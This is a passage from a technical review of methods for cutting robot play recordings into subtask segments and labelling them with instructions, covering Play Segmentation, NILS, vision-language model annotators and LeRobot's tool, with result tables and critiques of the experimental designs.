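In one version, the added segments were the true ones from step 1 that had lost their descriptions. In another, they were random segments, with lengths drawn uniformly from the range of the described segments' lengths. These random segments are windows by the definitions used here. The BabyAI score is the share of 512 tasks that the policy solves within 25 steps, and the CALVIN score is the average sequence length. The ± values are standard deviations over eight training runs in BabyAI and four in CALVIN.

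| Training data | BabyAI | CALVIN |
|---|---|---|
| Starting set only | 0.544 ± 0.009 | 1.230 ± 0.036 |
| Starting set and true segments | 0.843 ± 0.032 | 1.679 ± 0.105 |
| Starting set and random segments | 0.053 ± 0.006 | 1.169 ± 0.084 |
| All original descriptions | 0.907 ± 0.026 | 1.698 ± 0.040 |

True segments restored 82% of the lost performance in BabyAI and 96% in CALVIN. With random segments, the BabyAI policy lost nearly all of its performance. In CALVIN, random segments made no clear difference, even though they quadrupled the number of described examples. The drop of 0.06 is within the noise of four runs. If every instruction in a CALVIN chain had the same chance of success, the scores would correspond to about 57% per instruction for the starting set, 66% with true segments and 55% with random ones.

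In BabyAI, a "true" segment starts and ends exactly where the task did. In CALVIN, "true" segments are the ones that came with the dataset, and its labelling rule doesn't require them to start and end exactly with the task. The CALVIN comparison is therefore a better test of whether a segment should contain a completed task than of whether its boundaries should be exact.

### Why one policy collapsed and the other did not

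Hoepner and colleagues attribute the difference to task length, which varies more in BabyAI. A random segment there is therefore less likely to match a single completed instruction that the classifier can identify.

Their way of drawing lengths probably made this worse. If BabyAI's described segments range from 1 to 25 steps, the limits they set for their own cutting method, a uniform draw gives random segments of 13 steps on average. A typical task takes about four steps, so the average random segment would cover about three tasks. Long segments also supply more of the training data, because every step is a separate example. With nine random segments of 13 steps for each original segment of four, only about 3% of the examples would come from the original segments.

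An agent that walked to one of the eight BabyAI objects at random would succeed about one time in eight. This policy succeeded one time in nineteen, so failing to understand the instructions can't be its only problem. The descriptions had probably become almost uninformative, in which case the policy would learn, for each position, a blend of the steps that lead to the different objects. Following that blend may not lead to any of them.

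In CALVIN, the longest described segments are only twice as long as the shortest, so a randomly drawn length is roughly right. Hoepner and colleagues think that such a segment usually contains at most one task, plus some frames from other tasks. The CALVIN policy was also better protected because random segments outnumbered the original ones by three to one instead of nine to one, and because multicontext imitation learning let it learn from goal images as well.

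### Separating bad cuts from wrong descriptions

A random cut puts the wrong frames together. It also gives the classifier a kind of clip that was not in its training data, which makes the description more likely to be wrong. Arranging the BabyAI results by cut and description shows that the experiment does not separate these two effects.

| | Correct descriptions | Descriptions from the classifier |
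|---|---|---|
| True cuts | 0.907 | 0.843 |
| Random cuts | not tested | 0.053 |

The top row shows the effect of wrong descriptions alone. The classifier is wrong about 8% of the time and described 90% of the dataset, so about 7% of the segments had a wrong description. Success fell by 6 points. Hoepner and colleagues treat this result as a full recovery, but the drop is at least twice the standard deviation of either score.

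Hoepner and colleagues do not report how often the classifier was right about random segments, so nobody knows how much of the much larger fall to 0.053 comes from the cuts. BabyAI records the active instruction at every step, so they could have measured this accuracy by describing each random segment by the task that fills most of it. Even then, a segment that covers three equally long tasks would have the right description for only a third of its steps.

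Other experiments have studied wrong descriptions without bad cuts. Holk, Takanami and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations*, gave 30% of intact demonstrations the wrong instruction. They used LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, and compared policies trained with and without the demonstrations that their detection method flagged as wrong. Removing the flagged demonstrations raised success from 58.7% to 77.5% in the group of tasks that differ in their goals, but in the other three standard groups the change was small compared with the uncertainty. Holk and colleagues suggest that a policy can sometimes tell from the scene what to do and ignore the instruction. When they tested this by asking for a different object than the scene suggested, removing the flagged demonstrations raised success from 15.0% to 30.9%.

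In BabyAI, the scene does not help identify the target, because any of the eight objects could be the target. Wrong descriptions alone could therefore do a lot of damage.

Policies can still benefit from added descriptions when thousands of them are wrong, provided that each recording shows one complete task. Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Robotic Skill Acquisition via Instruction Augmentation with Vision-Language Models*, used a network that matches images with sentences to add descriptions to whole demonstrations by a real robot. People judged samples of these descriptions for accuracy. Without added descriptions, the policy followed 42.5% of new instructions. With 38,516 added descriptions, of which 69% were accurate, it followed 60.0%. With 800,000 at 57% accuracy, it followed only 35.0%. The number of descriptions changed along with their accuracy, so these results don't show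 how accurate descriptions must be to help.

Deng and colleagues tested the opposite case, bad cuts without wrong descriptions, in Minecraft. The GROOT policy used no sentences, but it still improved with better cuts. They also tried random cuts with the same spread of segment lengths as the learned cuts. On a scale where the best version in the comparison scores 100 on each task, GROOT averaged 63.3 with fixed-length segments, 79.9 with random cuts and 91.7 with learned cuts. More than half of the gain therefore came from realistic segment lengths, regardless of where the segments started.

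Hoepner and colleagues did not include such a control. In BabyAI, they could have drawn the lengths of random segments from those of the described segments, many of which last only one to three steps. Far fewer random segments would then have covered several tasks, which might have prevented part of the collapse without extra resources.

A wrong instruction is also easier to repair than a straddling window. In Holk and colleagues' tests on a real robot, the success rate was 73.8% when suspect instructions were left in, 78.8% when the demonstrations with those instructions were removed, and 90.0% when the instructions were corrected, with 80 trials behind each figure. Correcting the instructions was enough because the motion in those demonstrations was sound, whereas a straddling window has to be cut again before a new instruction can help.

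### Learning where to cut from false examples

Play Segmentation, the method Hoepner and colleagues propose, learns where to cut from the same small set of described segments. This set contains only good segments, so a network trained on it could learn to accept every segment.

They therefore make bad segments by shifting the ends of good ones by a random number of frames. If the drawer opens in frames 49 to 96 and the shift is 10 frames, the bad segments would be as follows.

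| Change | Frames | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| End later | 49–106 | Includes the first movement towards the block |
| End earlier | 49–86 | Stops before the drawer is fully open |
| Start earlier | 39–96 | Includes the end of the button press |
| Both ends further out | 39–106 | Includes parts of both neighbours |
| Whole segment later | 59–106 | Misses the start and runs on too long |
| Whole segment earlier | 39–86 | Starts too soon and misses the end |

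Their list does not include a segment that only starts too late, such as frames 59 to 96. People tend to overlook this error too. The omission matters less than it might because, when the recording is divided without gaps, a drawer segment that starts 10 frames late makes the button press before it end 10 frames late, and the list covers that error.

A single network then learns to predict both the probability that a run of frames is a complete subtask and the instruction that describes it, using a separate output for each. Only true segments are used to train the instruction output, because false segments have no correct instruction.

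The method assumes that the original ends are right and the altered ones are wrong. That holds in BabyAI, but moving a CALVIN segment by a few frames can produce one that CALVIN's rule would also have accepted. In CALVIN, the network is therefore partly learning how the labelling program tends to choose segments.

### Finding the best set of cuts

Once the network can judge any run of frames, the remaining problem is to choose cuts that work together. Let p(i, j) be the probability that frames i + 1 to j form a complete subtask. A segment that starts after frame i and ends at frame j gets the score

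q(i, j) = (1 − p(i, i+1)) · (1 − p(i, i+2)) · … · (1 − p(i, j−1)) · p(i, j)

The last factor is the probability that the subtask is complete at frame j, and each earlier factor is the probability that it was not yet complete at the corresponding frame. The score of a division is the product of its segments' scores. Every frame contributes exactly one factor, so a division does not score higher merely because it has fewer segments.

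Trying every possible division would take far too long, because a recording of T frames has 2^(T−1) of them. Dynamic programming avoids this by reusing the best division of each shorter stretch. Let B(j) be the best score for the first j frames, with B(0) = 1. Then

B(j) = the largest value of B(i) · q(i, j) over all i < j

The program works forward from the first frame and remembers which i gave the largest value each time. At the end, it traces these choices back to find the cuts. (In practice it adds logarithms instead of multiplying, because the products become extremely small.)

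For example, a robot presses a button in step 1 of a three-step recording and opens a drawer in steps 2 and 3. Suppose the network gives these invented probabilities.

| Run of steps | Probability that it is one complete subtask |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 |
| 1–2 | 0.5 |
| 1–3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 |
| 2–3 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.4 |

For step 1 alone, B(1) = 0.6. There are two ways to divide the first two steps. Two separate segments score 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, and a single segment scores (1 − 0.6) × 0.5 = 0.20, so B(2) = 0.20. For all three steps, the program compares three possible last segments:

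- Step 3 alone: B(2) × 0.4 = 0.08
- Steps 2 and 3: B(1) × (1 − 0.2) × 0.9 = 0.432
- All three steps: (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.5) × 0.2 = 0.04

The best division correctly cuts after step 1. If the program had stopped after two steps, it would have merged the button press with the first half of the drawer opening. The third step corrects this because steps 2 and 3 together look very much like a complete drawer opening.

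Hoepner and colleagues state that the computation their method needs grows with the cube of the number of frames, so doubling the length of a stretch multiplies it by eight. Some of this seems avoidable. They adapted the algorithm from earlier work by Sharma, Torralba and Andreas, in which the number of segments was known in advance, and their version still finds the best division into one segment, two segments and so on before choosing among them. The recursion above does not need that step, and its computation grows with the square of the number of frames. Limiting segment length reduces it further. In CALVIN, where they allow segments of 20 to 100 frames, each possible end has only 81 possible starts.

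To limit computation, the method divides a recording one stretch at a time. If the network gives the last segment of a stretch a probability above 50%, the next stretch begins where that segment ends. Otherwise, the next stretch begins at the start of that segment, so that a subtask cut off by the edge of the stretch can be segmented again.

### Cropping one action out of a longer window

Hoepner and colleagues compared Play Segmentation with two methods from video research. Both crop a single subtask out of a longer window.

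The first comes from *UnLoc* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2023). It combines the frames of a video with the text of an action's name and scores how well each frame fits that name. Hoepner and colleagues wrote their own version because no public code existed. They trained it on described segments with some surrounding play and marked the surrounding frames as "background". On new play, it takes a window of 25 steps in BabyAI or 100 frames in CALVIN and removes background frames from both ends. It keeps the remaining frames only if they all have the same name. The network must process the window once for every possible instruction, which becomes slow when there are many.

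The second comes from *TriDet* (Shi, Zhong and colleagues, 2023). For each moment in a video, it predicts which action is under way and how far away that action's start and end are. Because the edges of actions are often blurred, it estimates a probability for each nearby position and takes the weighted average of those positions instead of picking a single frame. Hoepner and colleagues gave it windows of 32 steps in BabyAI and 128 frames in CALVIN, and kept the action it was most confident about.

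Both methods can divide whole recordings if they are trained on whole recordings that people have annotated. *RoboSubtaskNet* (2026), for instance, trains on robot videos in which people labelled every frame with a subtask. The methods can learn much less from described segments scattered through play.

Cropping fails when the window contains several subtasks. A 25-step window in BabyAI covers about six tasks of four steps each. In each training example, one of those tasks was labelled and the others were treated as background, even though one of the others might be the labelled task in another example. The network is therefore trained on contradictory examples of background. Because no single window size suits tasks of such varied length, Hoepner and colleagues conclude that cropping is only suitable when instructions have similar lengths.

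### What the learned cuts gained

The table shows the results for all three methods. The first two columns are for BabyAI, where the true boundaries are known.

| Source of added segments | Cuts at a true boundary | Correct descriptions | BabyAI score | CALVIN score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play Segmentation | 82.6% | 51.6% | 0.702 ± 0.023 | 1.477 ± 0.092 |
| UnLoc | 28.3% | 35.3% | 0.583 ± 0.020 | 1.315 ± 0.035 |
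| TriDet | 33.8% | 32.3% | 0.261 ± 0.134 | 1.394 ± 0.043 |

If tasks average four steps, a random cut would hit a boundary 25% of the time, so the two cropping methods did little better than chance in BabyAI. Play Segmentation did much better. For every 100 true boundaries, it made about 76 cuts, of which 13 were wrong. But it found only 62.7% of the true boundaries, so it often joined neighbouring tasks, and it produced too few segments of one to three steps.

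Bad cuts lead to wrong descriptions. The separate classifier was correct on about 92% of well-cut BabyAI segments, while Play Segmentation described only 52% of its own segments correctly. Hoepner and colleagues point out that the true figures are somewhat higher for all three methods, because BabyAI tasks sometimes overlap and the records list only one.

The accuracy of the descriptions alone does not predict the policy's success. UnLoc and TriDet had similar error rates, but UnLoc's segments slightly improved the BabyAI policy, while TriDet's roughly halved its success. According to Hoepner and colleagues, UnLoc had little effect because its segments were very short and so supplied few training examples. TriDet's results also varied enormously between training runs.

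In BabyAI, Play Segmentation started from 10% of the original descriptions and beat a policy trained on 25% of them (0.645 ± 0.020), so it helped more than increasing the human annotation 2.5-fold. In CALVIN, the policy trained on 50% of the descriptions, twice the starting set, scored 1.411 ± 0.085. Play Segmentation's lead of 0.07 over that policy is smaller than the spread of either, so it is safer to treat the two as equal. TriDet came within 0.08 of Play Segmentation in CALVIN, which supports the idea that cropping works when lengths are similar.

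Play Segmentation restored 44% of the lost performance in BabyAI and 53% in CALVIN. True segments with the classifier's descriptions restored far more, so better cuts could still improve performance considerably.

For CALVIN, Hoepner and colleagues also discarded segments whose description was uncertain, following Xiao and colleagues. They set the confidence threshold so that 90% of the descriptions in a validation set were correct. The project page for *Play Segmentation* calls this filtering important for avoiding wrong descriptions, but neither it nor the paper gives results without the filter. The validation set contains only properly cut segments, so the 90% may not hold for segments the program cut badly.

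### What the experiment leaves open

CALVIN's original descriptions are spread evenly over its 34 tasks, but Play Segmentation adds many more segments for some tasks than for others. The policy tended to improve most on the tasks that gained the most segments. Hoepner and colleagues suggest this imbalance as a possible reason for the gap between their method and true segments. They could have tested this by capping the number of segments per task, or by giving the true segments the same imbalance.

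Nobody has marked the boundaries in CALVIN's play data, so the cuts there could not be checked. A higher policy score on CALVIN could come from better cuts, better descriptions or a luckier mix of tasks. Marking the boundaries by hand in a few hours of the play would be enough to measure how accurate the cuts are.

The CALVIN policy was also fairly weak. Even with all the original descriptions, it scored 1.698, compared with 2.64 for HULC on a single desk. A stronger policy might be less affected by bad segments because it has learned more from other data, or it might reproduce their errors more closely.

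No one seems to have directly replicated the comparison between true and random segments. The closest later work, *Task Robustness via Re-Labelling Vision-Action Robot Data* (Kuramshin, Aslan and colleagues, 2026), starts from demonstrations that already have an instruction and uses a vision-language model to divide them into subtasks. It compares the resulting policies with ones trained on the uncut demonstrations, not on random cuts. The model did poorly when asked for the cuts in a single step, and better when it first listed the expected subtasks from the overall instruction and the opening image, then looked for each of them in the video. Play data has no overall instruction from which to make such a list.

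## Cutting recordings with object tracking and vision-language models

Play Segmentation learns where to cut by training on described segments, so somebody has to describe part of the recordings first. Other methods skip that step by using networks already trained on other pictures, video and text, without training them further on the robot's recordings. An early example is NILS (Natural language Instruction Labeling for Scalability), which Blank, Reuss and colleagues (2024) presented in *Scaling Robot Policy Learning via Zero-Shot Labeling with Foundation Models*.

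### How NILS places a boundary

NILS works through a recording as follows:

1. Take eight evenly spaced frames and ask Gemini, Google's vision-language model, to name the objects in each. Names vary between frames, so a detector draws a box around every named object, and NILS treats names with strongly overlapping boxes as synonyms. A language model then notes which objects can move, contain others or change state.
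2. Follow each object's outline through the video, and estimate depth from the images. Record when an object moves or changes position relative to another, when its state changes, when the gripper comes close to it, and when the gripper opens. Turn each observation into a stock sentence with a time, such as "Drawer changed from open to closed."
3. Score each moment at which something changed for an object, and mark it as a keystate if the score exceeds a threshold.
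4. Where several keystates lie close together, keep only the one with the highest score.
5. Give a language model the stock sentences from between two keystates, and ask it which task the robot did.

The score in step 3 is a weighted sum,

S(o) = Σ_k α_k S_k(o)

where o is the candidate keystate, S_k(o) is the confidence of signal k that something changed there, and α_k is that signal's weight. NILS gives all signals the same weight.

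Suppose there are four signals, each with a weight of 1/4, and the threshold is 0.25, one of the values Blank and colleagues used. The confidences in this example are invented. When the hand lets go of the open drawer, the confidence might be 0.8 for the drawer's state, 0.6 for its movement, 1 for the gripper's opening and 0.4 for the gripper's distance from the handle. The score is 0.7, so the moment becomes a keystate. If a shadow makes the drawer look open for an instant during a button press, only the state signal responds, with a confidence of 0.8. The score is then 0.2, so NILS does not mark a keystate.

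This protection fails when the signals share a cause. If the tracker loses the drawer's outline, the drawer's apparent movement, position and distance from the gripper can jump together. Blank and colleagues report that noise sometimes triggers every signal at once and gives a false boundary a high score.

The prompt in step 5 tells the language model that the robot can only have done one task and to concentrate on the most frequent and precise observations. So if NILS misses the boundary between the drawer opening and the block pickup, the description will probably name only one of them. The 2020 instruction to describe only the main actions hid straddling windows in much the same way.

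### How much accuracy the cuts cost

Blank and colleagues asked people to judge the descriptions of 14 long recordings, which contained 288 tasks in total. Twelve of the recordings, with 20 tasks each, came from BridgeV2, a public collection of robot manipulation recordings. The other two, with 24 tasks each, came from an hour of play that the team had recorded in a toy kitchen.

| Method | Source of the cuts | Descriptions judged correct |
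|---|---|---|
| NILS | NILS | 66% |
| NILS | True boundaries | 84% |
| GPT-4o | True boundaries | 51% |
| Gemini 1.5 | True boundaries | 16% |

The two NILS results differ only in the cuts, so bad cuts lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points and account for just over half of all the errors. With about 288 descriptions, chance could move that difference by about 7 points either way. Accuracy here measures only whether the description was right, and a segment that starts a second late can still have a correct description, so the 18 points do not reflect all the frames labeled with the wrong command.

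When Blank and colleagues removed the step that combines object names from several frames, accuracy with NILS's own cuts fell from 66% to 38%, a larger loss than poor cuts caused.

The results for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 are now mainly of historical interest. Both models received eight frames per clip, and they often named the right object but were wrong about what had happened to it. NILS also uses a Gemini model to write its descriptions, so much of its advantage probably comes from giving that model a written list of changes instead of pictures.

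The table compares NILS's cuts with the true boundaries. Precision is the share of cuts that fall near a true boundary, and recall is the share of true boundaries that have a cut nearby.

| Recording and signals | Precision / recall within 8 frames | Precision / recall within 16 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen play, gripper opening only | 35% / 32% | 73% / 65% |
| Kitchen play, video only | 42% / 40% | 66% / 62% |
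| Kitchen play, all signals | 50% / 46% | 75% / 69% |
| CALVIN, video only | 37% / 21% | 53% / 31% |

The hour of kitchen play contains 439 subtasks, so they average about 8 seconds each. At 30 frames a second, a random cut would fall within 16 frames (about half a second) of a boundary about 13% of the time, and NILS does far better. But only half of its cuts fall within a quarter of a second of a boundary. If misses were independent, a recall of 69% would mean that NILS found both boundaries of fewer than half the subtasks.

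At the looser tolerance, cutting whenever the gripper opens works almost as well as using all the signals. The other signals mostly help place the cut more exactly. They are also needed for actions a robot can do without opening its gripper, such as pushing a door shut, and for recordings that do not include the gripper's state.

In CALVIN, NILS made only about 58 cuts for every 100 true boundaries, so its segments covered 1.7 subtasks on average. The reference boundaries presumably came from the simulator's record of the objects. The detectors were trained on real scenes, and Blank and colleagues had to rework the prompts before the detectors found any objects in the simulator. NILS also has trouble telling similar blocks apart, and many of CALVIN's tasks center on blocks.

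Blank and colleagues estimate that describing 31,000 BridgeV2 recordings costs about $200 with NILS, compared with roughly $5,000 with online workers.

### Policies trained on NILS's descriptions

For their main test on a real robot, Blank and colleagues trained a policy called Octo twice on the same BridgeV2 recordings, once with human descriptions and once with NILS's. They tested each version on two tasks, with 15 trials per task. The policy succeeded in 19 of 30 trials with NILS's descriptions and 18 with human ones. This is encouraging for NILS's descriptions, but it doesn't test the cuts, because only the descriptions changed.

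An appendix describes a smaller experiment on the kitchen play recordings, which NILS had to cut into segments as well as label. Blank and colleagues trained three policies and tested each on 12 tasks, three times per task.

| Cuts and descriptions | Successes out of 36 | Right object or task attempted, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 20 | 32 |
| NILS, ambiguous segments removed | 17 | 30 |
| NILS, ambiguous segments kept | 10 | 21 |

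The gap between 20 and 17 could easily be due to chance, but the drop to 10 is less likely to be. When the language model was unsure and offered several instructions for a segment, that policy's training data included the segment once with each instruction. Some of these segments may have been ambiguous because they held parts of two subtasks, but the experiment does not separate bad cuts from uncertain descriptions of good ones.

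None of the three policies was trained on fixed or random windows, so the experiment can't show how much NILS's cuts improved on cutting by length. No one seems to have published that comparison for a robot policy trained on cuts from off-the-shelf models. The closest results are for Play Segmentation and for the Minecraft policies of Deng and colleagues.

### One model for cutting and describing

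By 2026, several groups had replaced these detectors and trackers with a single vision-language model that processes the video and outputs segment times and sentences. Kuramshin and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro for the two-step method mentioned earlier, in which the model lists the expected subtasks and then locates their start and end times in the video. The model is given the opening frame when it makes the list, so it can adapt the subtasks to the scene. For example, "place bowl in the top drawer" needs an extra subtask if the drawer is shut.

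Kuramshin and colleagues judged the improvement by inspecting the results and did not measure how far the cuts were from the true boundaries. The worked example in their prompt gives times in whole seconds. An error of half a second at each end would be serious for the 48-frame drawer opening used earlier, which lasts 1.6 seconds.

In *From Foundation to Application*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote explicit rules for when a new subtask begins. They used the open model Qwen3.6-27B to cut and describe the training data for LingBot-VLA 2.0, about 60,000 hours of robot recordings and videos of people's hands. Where a robot has several cameras, the model receives the overhead and wrist views together. It may start a new subtask only if the object changes, the type of action changes, or a sustained pause marks the move to a new goal. It gives each subtask one of 18 labels, an object and a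 short instruction. Fifteen labels name manipulations such as "open", "pour" and "press". The others are "transit" for movement with an empty hand, "idle", and "other".

These rules settle some of the cases on which human annotators disagree, but they may also cut the hand's approach out of many actions. In the drawer example, the hand's movement to the handle would probably count as "transit", so the segment for opening the drawer would start with the hand already at the handle, like a window with a missing start. Each video also has an instruction for the whole task, which covers this movement. Wu and colleagues report how common and how long each type of action is, but they do not compare the cuts with human ones in their account of the annotation.

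Long recordings still have to be split into windows, because a model can take in only a limited number of images at once. *PDRVLA* (2026) describes subtask annotation for about 1.88 million episodes. The pipeline samples one frame a second, more for short recordings, and gives the model at most 128 frames at a time. Neighbouring windows share 16 frames, and a program merges the results into one division of the whole episode, so a window edge need not become a subtask boundary. The episodes average less than 40 seconds, so most fit in a single window. An hour of play would need about 32 windows, and its division into subtasks would depend much more on the merging.

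### Adding the arm's motion

Video alone can hide the moment when a gripper closes, especially if the arm blocks the camera. Suzuki, Shimizu and Ogata (2025), in *Proprioception Enhances Vision Language Model in Generating Captions and Subtask Segmentations*, therefore gave GPT-4V the robot's joint angles, the position and orientation of its hand, and the gripper opening alongside the images. The model wrote a caption for every twentieth frame. Another network turned each caption into a list of numbers e, and the program placed a boundary between neighbouring captions j and j + 1 if

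cos(e_j, e_{j+1}) < 0.65

that is, if the captions differed enough in meaning. So a change from "the robot arm is grasping the door handle" to one about turning it might produce a cut.

Suzuki and colleagues tried this on 22 simulated recordings of a person opening a door or moving a cereal box. With motion data, the captions included more detail about direction and position, and the program found more boundaries. They considered the cuts more accurate, but they only counted them and inspected examples, without scoring them against marked boundaries. The extra cuts could equally have produced more partial segments. The researchers also found false boundaries where two captions differed only in wording, because the program compares sentences instead of the motion itself.

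Motion data can also go into a network that, unlike the methods above, has to be trained specifically to cut recordings. *Learning Multi-Task Robot Trajectory Segmentation from Visual and Kinematic Streams* presents RoboSegNet, which combines images with arm movements to predict the probability of a boundary at each moment. It can split an insertion into grasping, inserting and nudging.

### LeRobot's tool and its measured errors

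The annotation tool in LeRobot, an open-source robotics library from the company Hugging Face, makes this kind of cutting available to anyone with a suitable graphics card. According to Hugging Face's *Annotation Pipeline*, it works as follows:

1. Take a frame every half second and arrange the frames in grids, with the time printed in the corner of each.
2. Have a vision-language model describe only what it sees, without guessing the task.
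3. Give the model its own description and the same frames, and ask it to divide the episode into subtasks. A new one starts when an object becomes held, is released or reaches a new place, when a lid opens or closes, or when contents move.
4. Join the results so that every frame belongs to exactly one subtask.

An optional last pass shows the model each segment with its neighbours and lets it correct the label's wording but not the segment's boundaries, so a segment that straddles two actions will still straddle them.

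Hugging Face's *Extensive Language Support in LeRobot Dataset* (2026) puts the cost at about $1.20 for 100 episodes of 30 seconds each. At that rate, the seven hours of play from 2019 would cost about $10, compared with at least $700 at Wei and colleagues' rate for segments that people correct.

The article also reports how well the tool cuts recordings. *Temporal and Semantic Evaluation Metrics*, a 2024 paper, had already proposed scoring a model's cuts and descriptions separately, which *WGO Bench* also allows. The LeRobot tool scored as follows with Qwen3.6-27B.

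| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Segments that match human ones (F1) | 0.197 |
| Correct descriptions among matched segments | 0.610 |
| Both together | 0.121 |

F1 combines the share of the tool's segments that match a human one with the share of human segments that the tool found. If the tool produced as many segments as the annotators, only about one in five matched. So the cuts are a far greater problem than the descriptions, and Hugging Face also names them as the main thing to improve. The article calls the combined score roughly 1.8 times the open baseline's 0.110, but 0.121 is only 1.1 times as high. The F1 of 0.197 is 1.8 times 0.110, so the comparison probably mixed two measures.

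A difference in conventions is unlikely to explain most of the errors, because the tool's approach to segmentation comes from the makers of the benchmark. The tool's default limit of eight subtasks per episode may have lowered the score, since the benchmark's videos have up to 58. Anyone using the tool on play data would have to raise that limit.

These scores are not directly comparable with NILS's. A segment needs two good boundaries to match, so a method that places 70% of its boundaries correctly might get only half of its segments right. The recordings also differ, because WGO Bench contains assigned tasks, not play. *RoboSubtaskNet* reports an F1 of 94% for a network trained on human labels for every frame. That score is on its own dataset, where each task follows a fixed order such as reach, pick, move, place and retract. Play has no fixed order for a network to learn. On videos of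 people preparing breakfast, the reported F1 is 30%.

*Critic in the Loop*, a 2026 paper on long robot tasks, argues more broadly that several automatic keystate finders lack explicit constraints from physical space and are therefore prone to severe hallucinations on real robots. This is a judgement from the paper's review of earlier work, not a measurement, but LeRobot's low score is some reason to take it seriously.

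### Companies that describe clips automatically

Robotics companies also use models to write descriptions. Figure trained *Helix*, its system for controlling humanoid robots, on about 500 hours of remotely controlled behaviour. Figure gave a vision-language model clips from the robot's cameras and asked what instruction would have produced "the action seen in this video". This is close to the question annotators answered in 2020, and it too makes sense only if each clip contains an action someone might ask for. Figure calls the inputs "segmented video clips", which could mean either windows of a set length or segments with chosen start and end points.

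Describing a clip correctly is hard even when the clip is supplied. Choghari, Sansone and colleagues (2026), in *The Path to Large Scale Dense Video Captioning*, tested dozens of ways to have models describe hands handling objects. Their best version produced acceptable descriptions 63.7% of the time. Giving the model the raw video worked worst. With the smaller model they used for most tests, a collage of close-ups of the hands before, during and after the action worked best. The project, at the data company Scale AI, leaves finding start and end times to a later phase.

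### One subtask or several

Researchers will still have to decide how much behaviour belongs in one subtask, even with better models. *PerturBot* (Liu, Sima and colleagues, 2026) used a vision-language model to split recordings much more finely than Wu and colleagues did. The table shows how five sets of rules would divide the task of moving a mug from a table to a plate.

| Source of the rules | Resulting subtasks |
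|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Move |
| Hugging Face | Pick up, place |
| Kuramshin and colleagues | Grasp, lift, move, place |
| Liu and colleagues | Grasp, lift, move, put down |
| *RoboSubtaskNet* | Reach, pick, move, place, retract |

All of these can be correct, since each cut falls at a visible change in what the robot is doing. *RoboSubtaskNet* needs short subtasks because each label triggers a ready-made robot skill. A person in a kitchen would more likely say "put the mug on the plate" and expect the robot to work out the steps.

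That difference can recreate the original problem even when the cuts are placed perfectly. Under the rules of Kuramshin and colleagues, "place the white mug on the plate" describes only the last movement, when the gripper already holds the mug above the plate. A policy trained only on such segments would have no example of carrying out that instruction starting with an empty gripper. Relative to the user's command, the segment is a partial window with its start missing. Training segments that are too long cause the opposite problem. A policy trained only on whole moves may put the mug down after someone asks it just to pick it up.

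Kuramshin and colleagues reduced the first risk by keeping the uncut demonstrations in the training mixture. They then tested the policy on familiar instructions in scenes where it had not seen those instructions. The table compares training on the uncut demonstrations alone with training on a mixture that adds the shorter segments but no extra wordings.

| Result in new scenes | π0-FAST, original | π0-FAST, with segments | Octo, original | Octo, with segments |
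|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single goal completed | 28% | 31% | 7% | 27% |
| One of two goals completed | 73% | 82% | 13% | 50% |
| Both goals completed | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Training on the segments helped Octo a great deal with single goals, but afterwards neither policy ever completed both goals. The test had only seven new tasks, and π0-FAST had completed both goals only 7% of the time before, so its fall to zero is weak evidence. In a separate test with reworded instructions, the full method also helped more with single goals than with pairs. Kuramshin and colleagues suspect the cause is a mismatch between the short sentences on their segments and the longer commands in the test.

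Short segments can still be useful as additional data. Liu and colleagues cut up recordings of random motion and failed attempts, discarded the unusable parts, and described the rest by what the robot actually did, such as moving an empty gripper to the left and opening it. Adding these segments raised a real robot's successes from 21 to 28 in 50 pick-and-place trials. In separate trials, the robot lifted its arm after grasping nothing in 44% of them, down from 82%. But the segments came from additional recordings, so the improvement cannot be credited to the cutting alone.

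Datasets made by people differ in the same way. The median subtask lasts 8.6 seconds in *FineART* and 3.5 seconds in ABC-130K, another large dataset of two-armed manipulation, although the arms move at similar speeds. *FineART* attributes the difference to what each dataset counts as a subtask, since its own segments more often cover several stages, while those in ABC-130K tend to be single actions such as grabbing or passing.

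*FineART* also shows how much the form of the test command can matter. On a long task in which a person gave one subtask command at a time, a policy trained on subtasks succeeded in 76% of trials, against 16% for a matched policy without that training. Without step-by-step commands, the two policies averaged 28% and 26% over six tasks. A policy trained on subtasks can also predict its own next subtask from the user's broader request. Its internal commands then follow the same conventions as its training segments, so the user does not have to know them.
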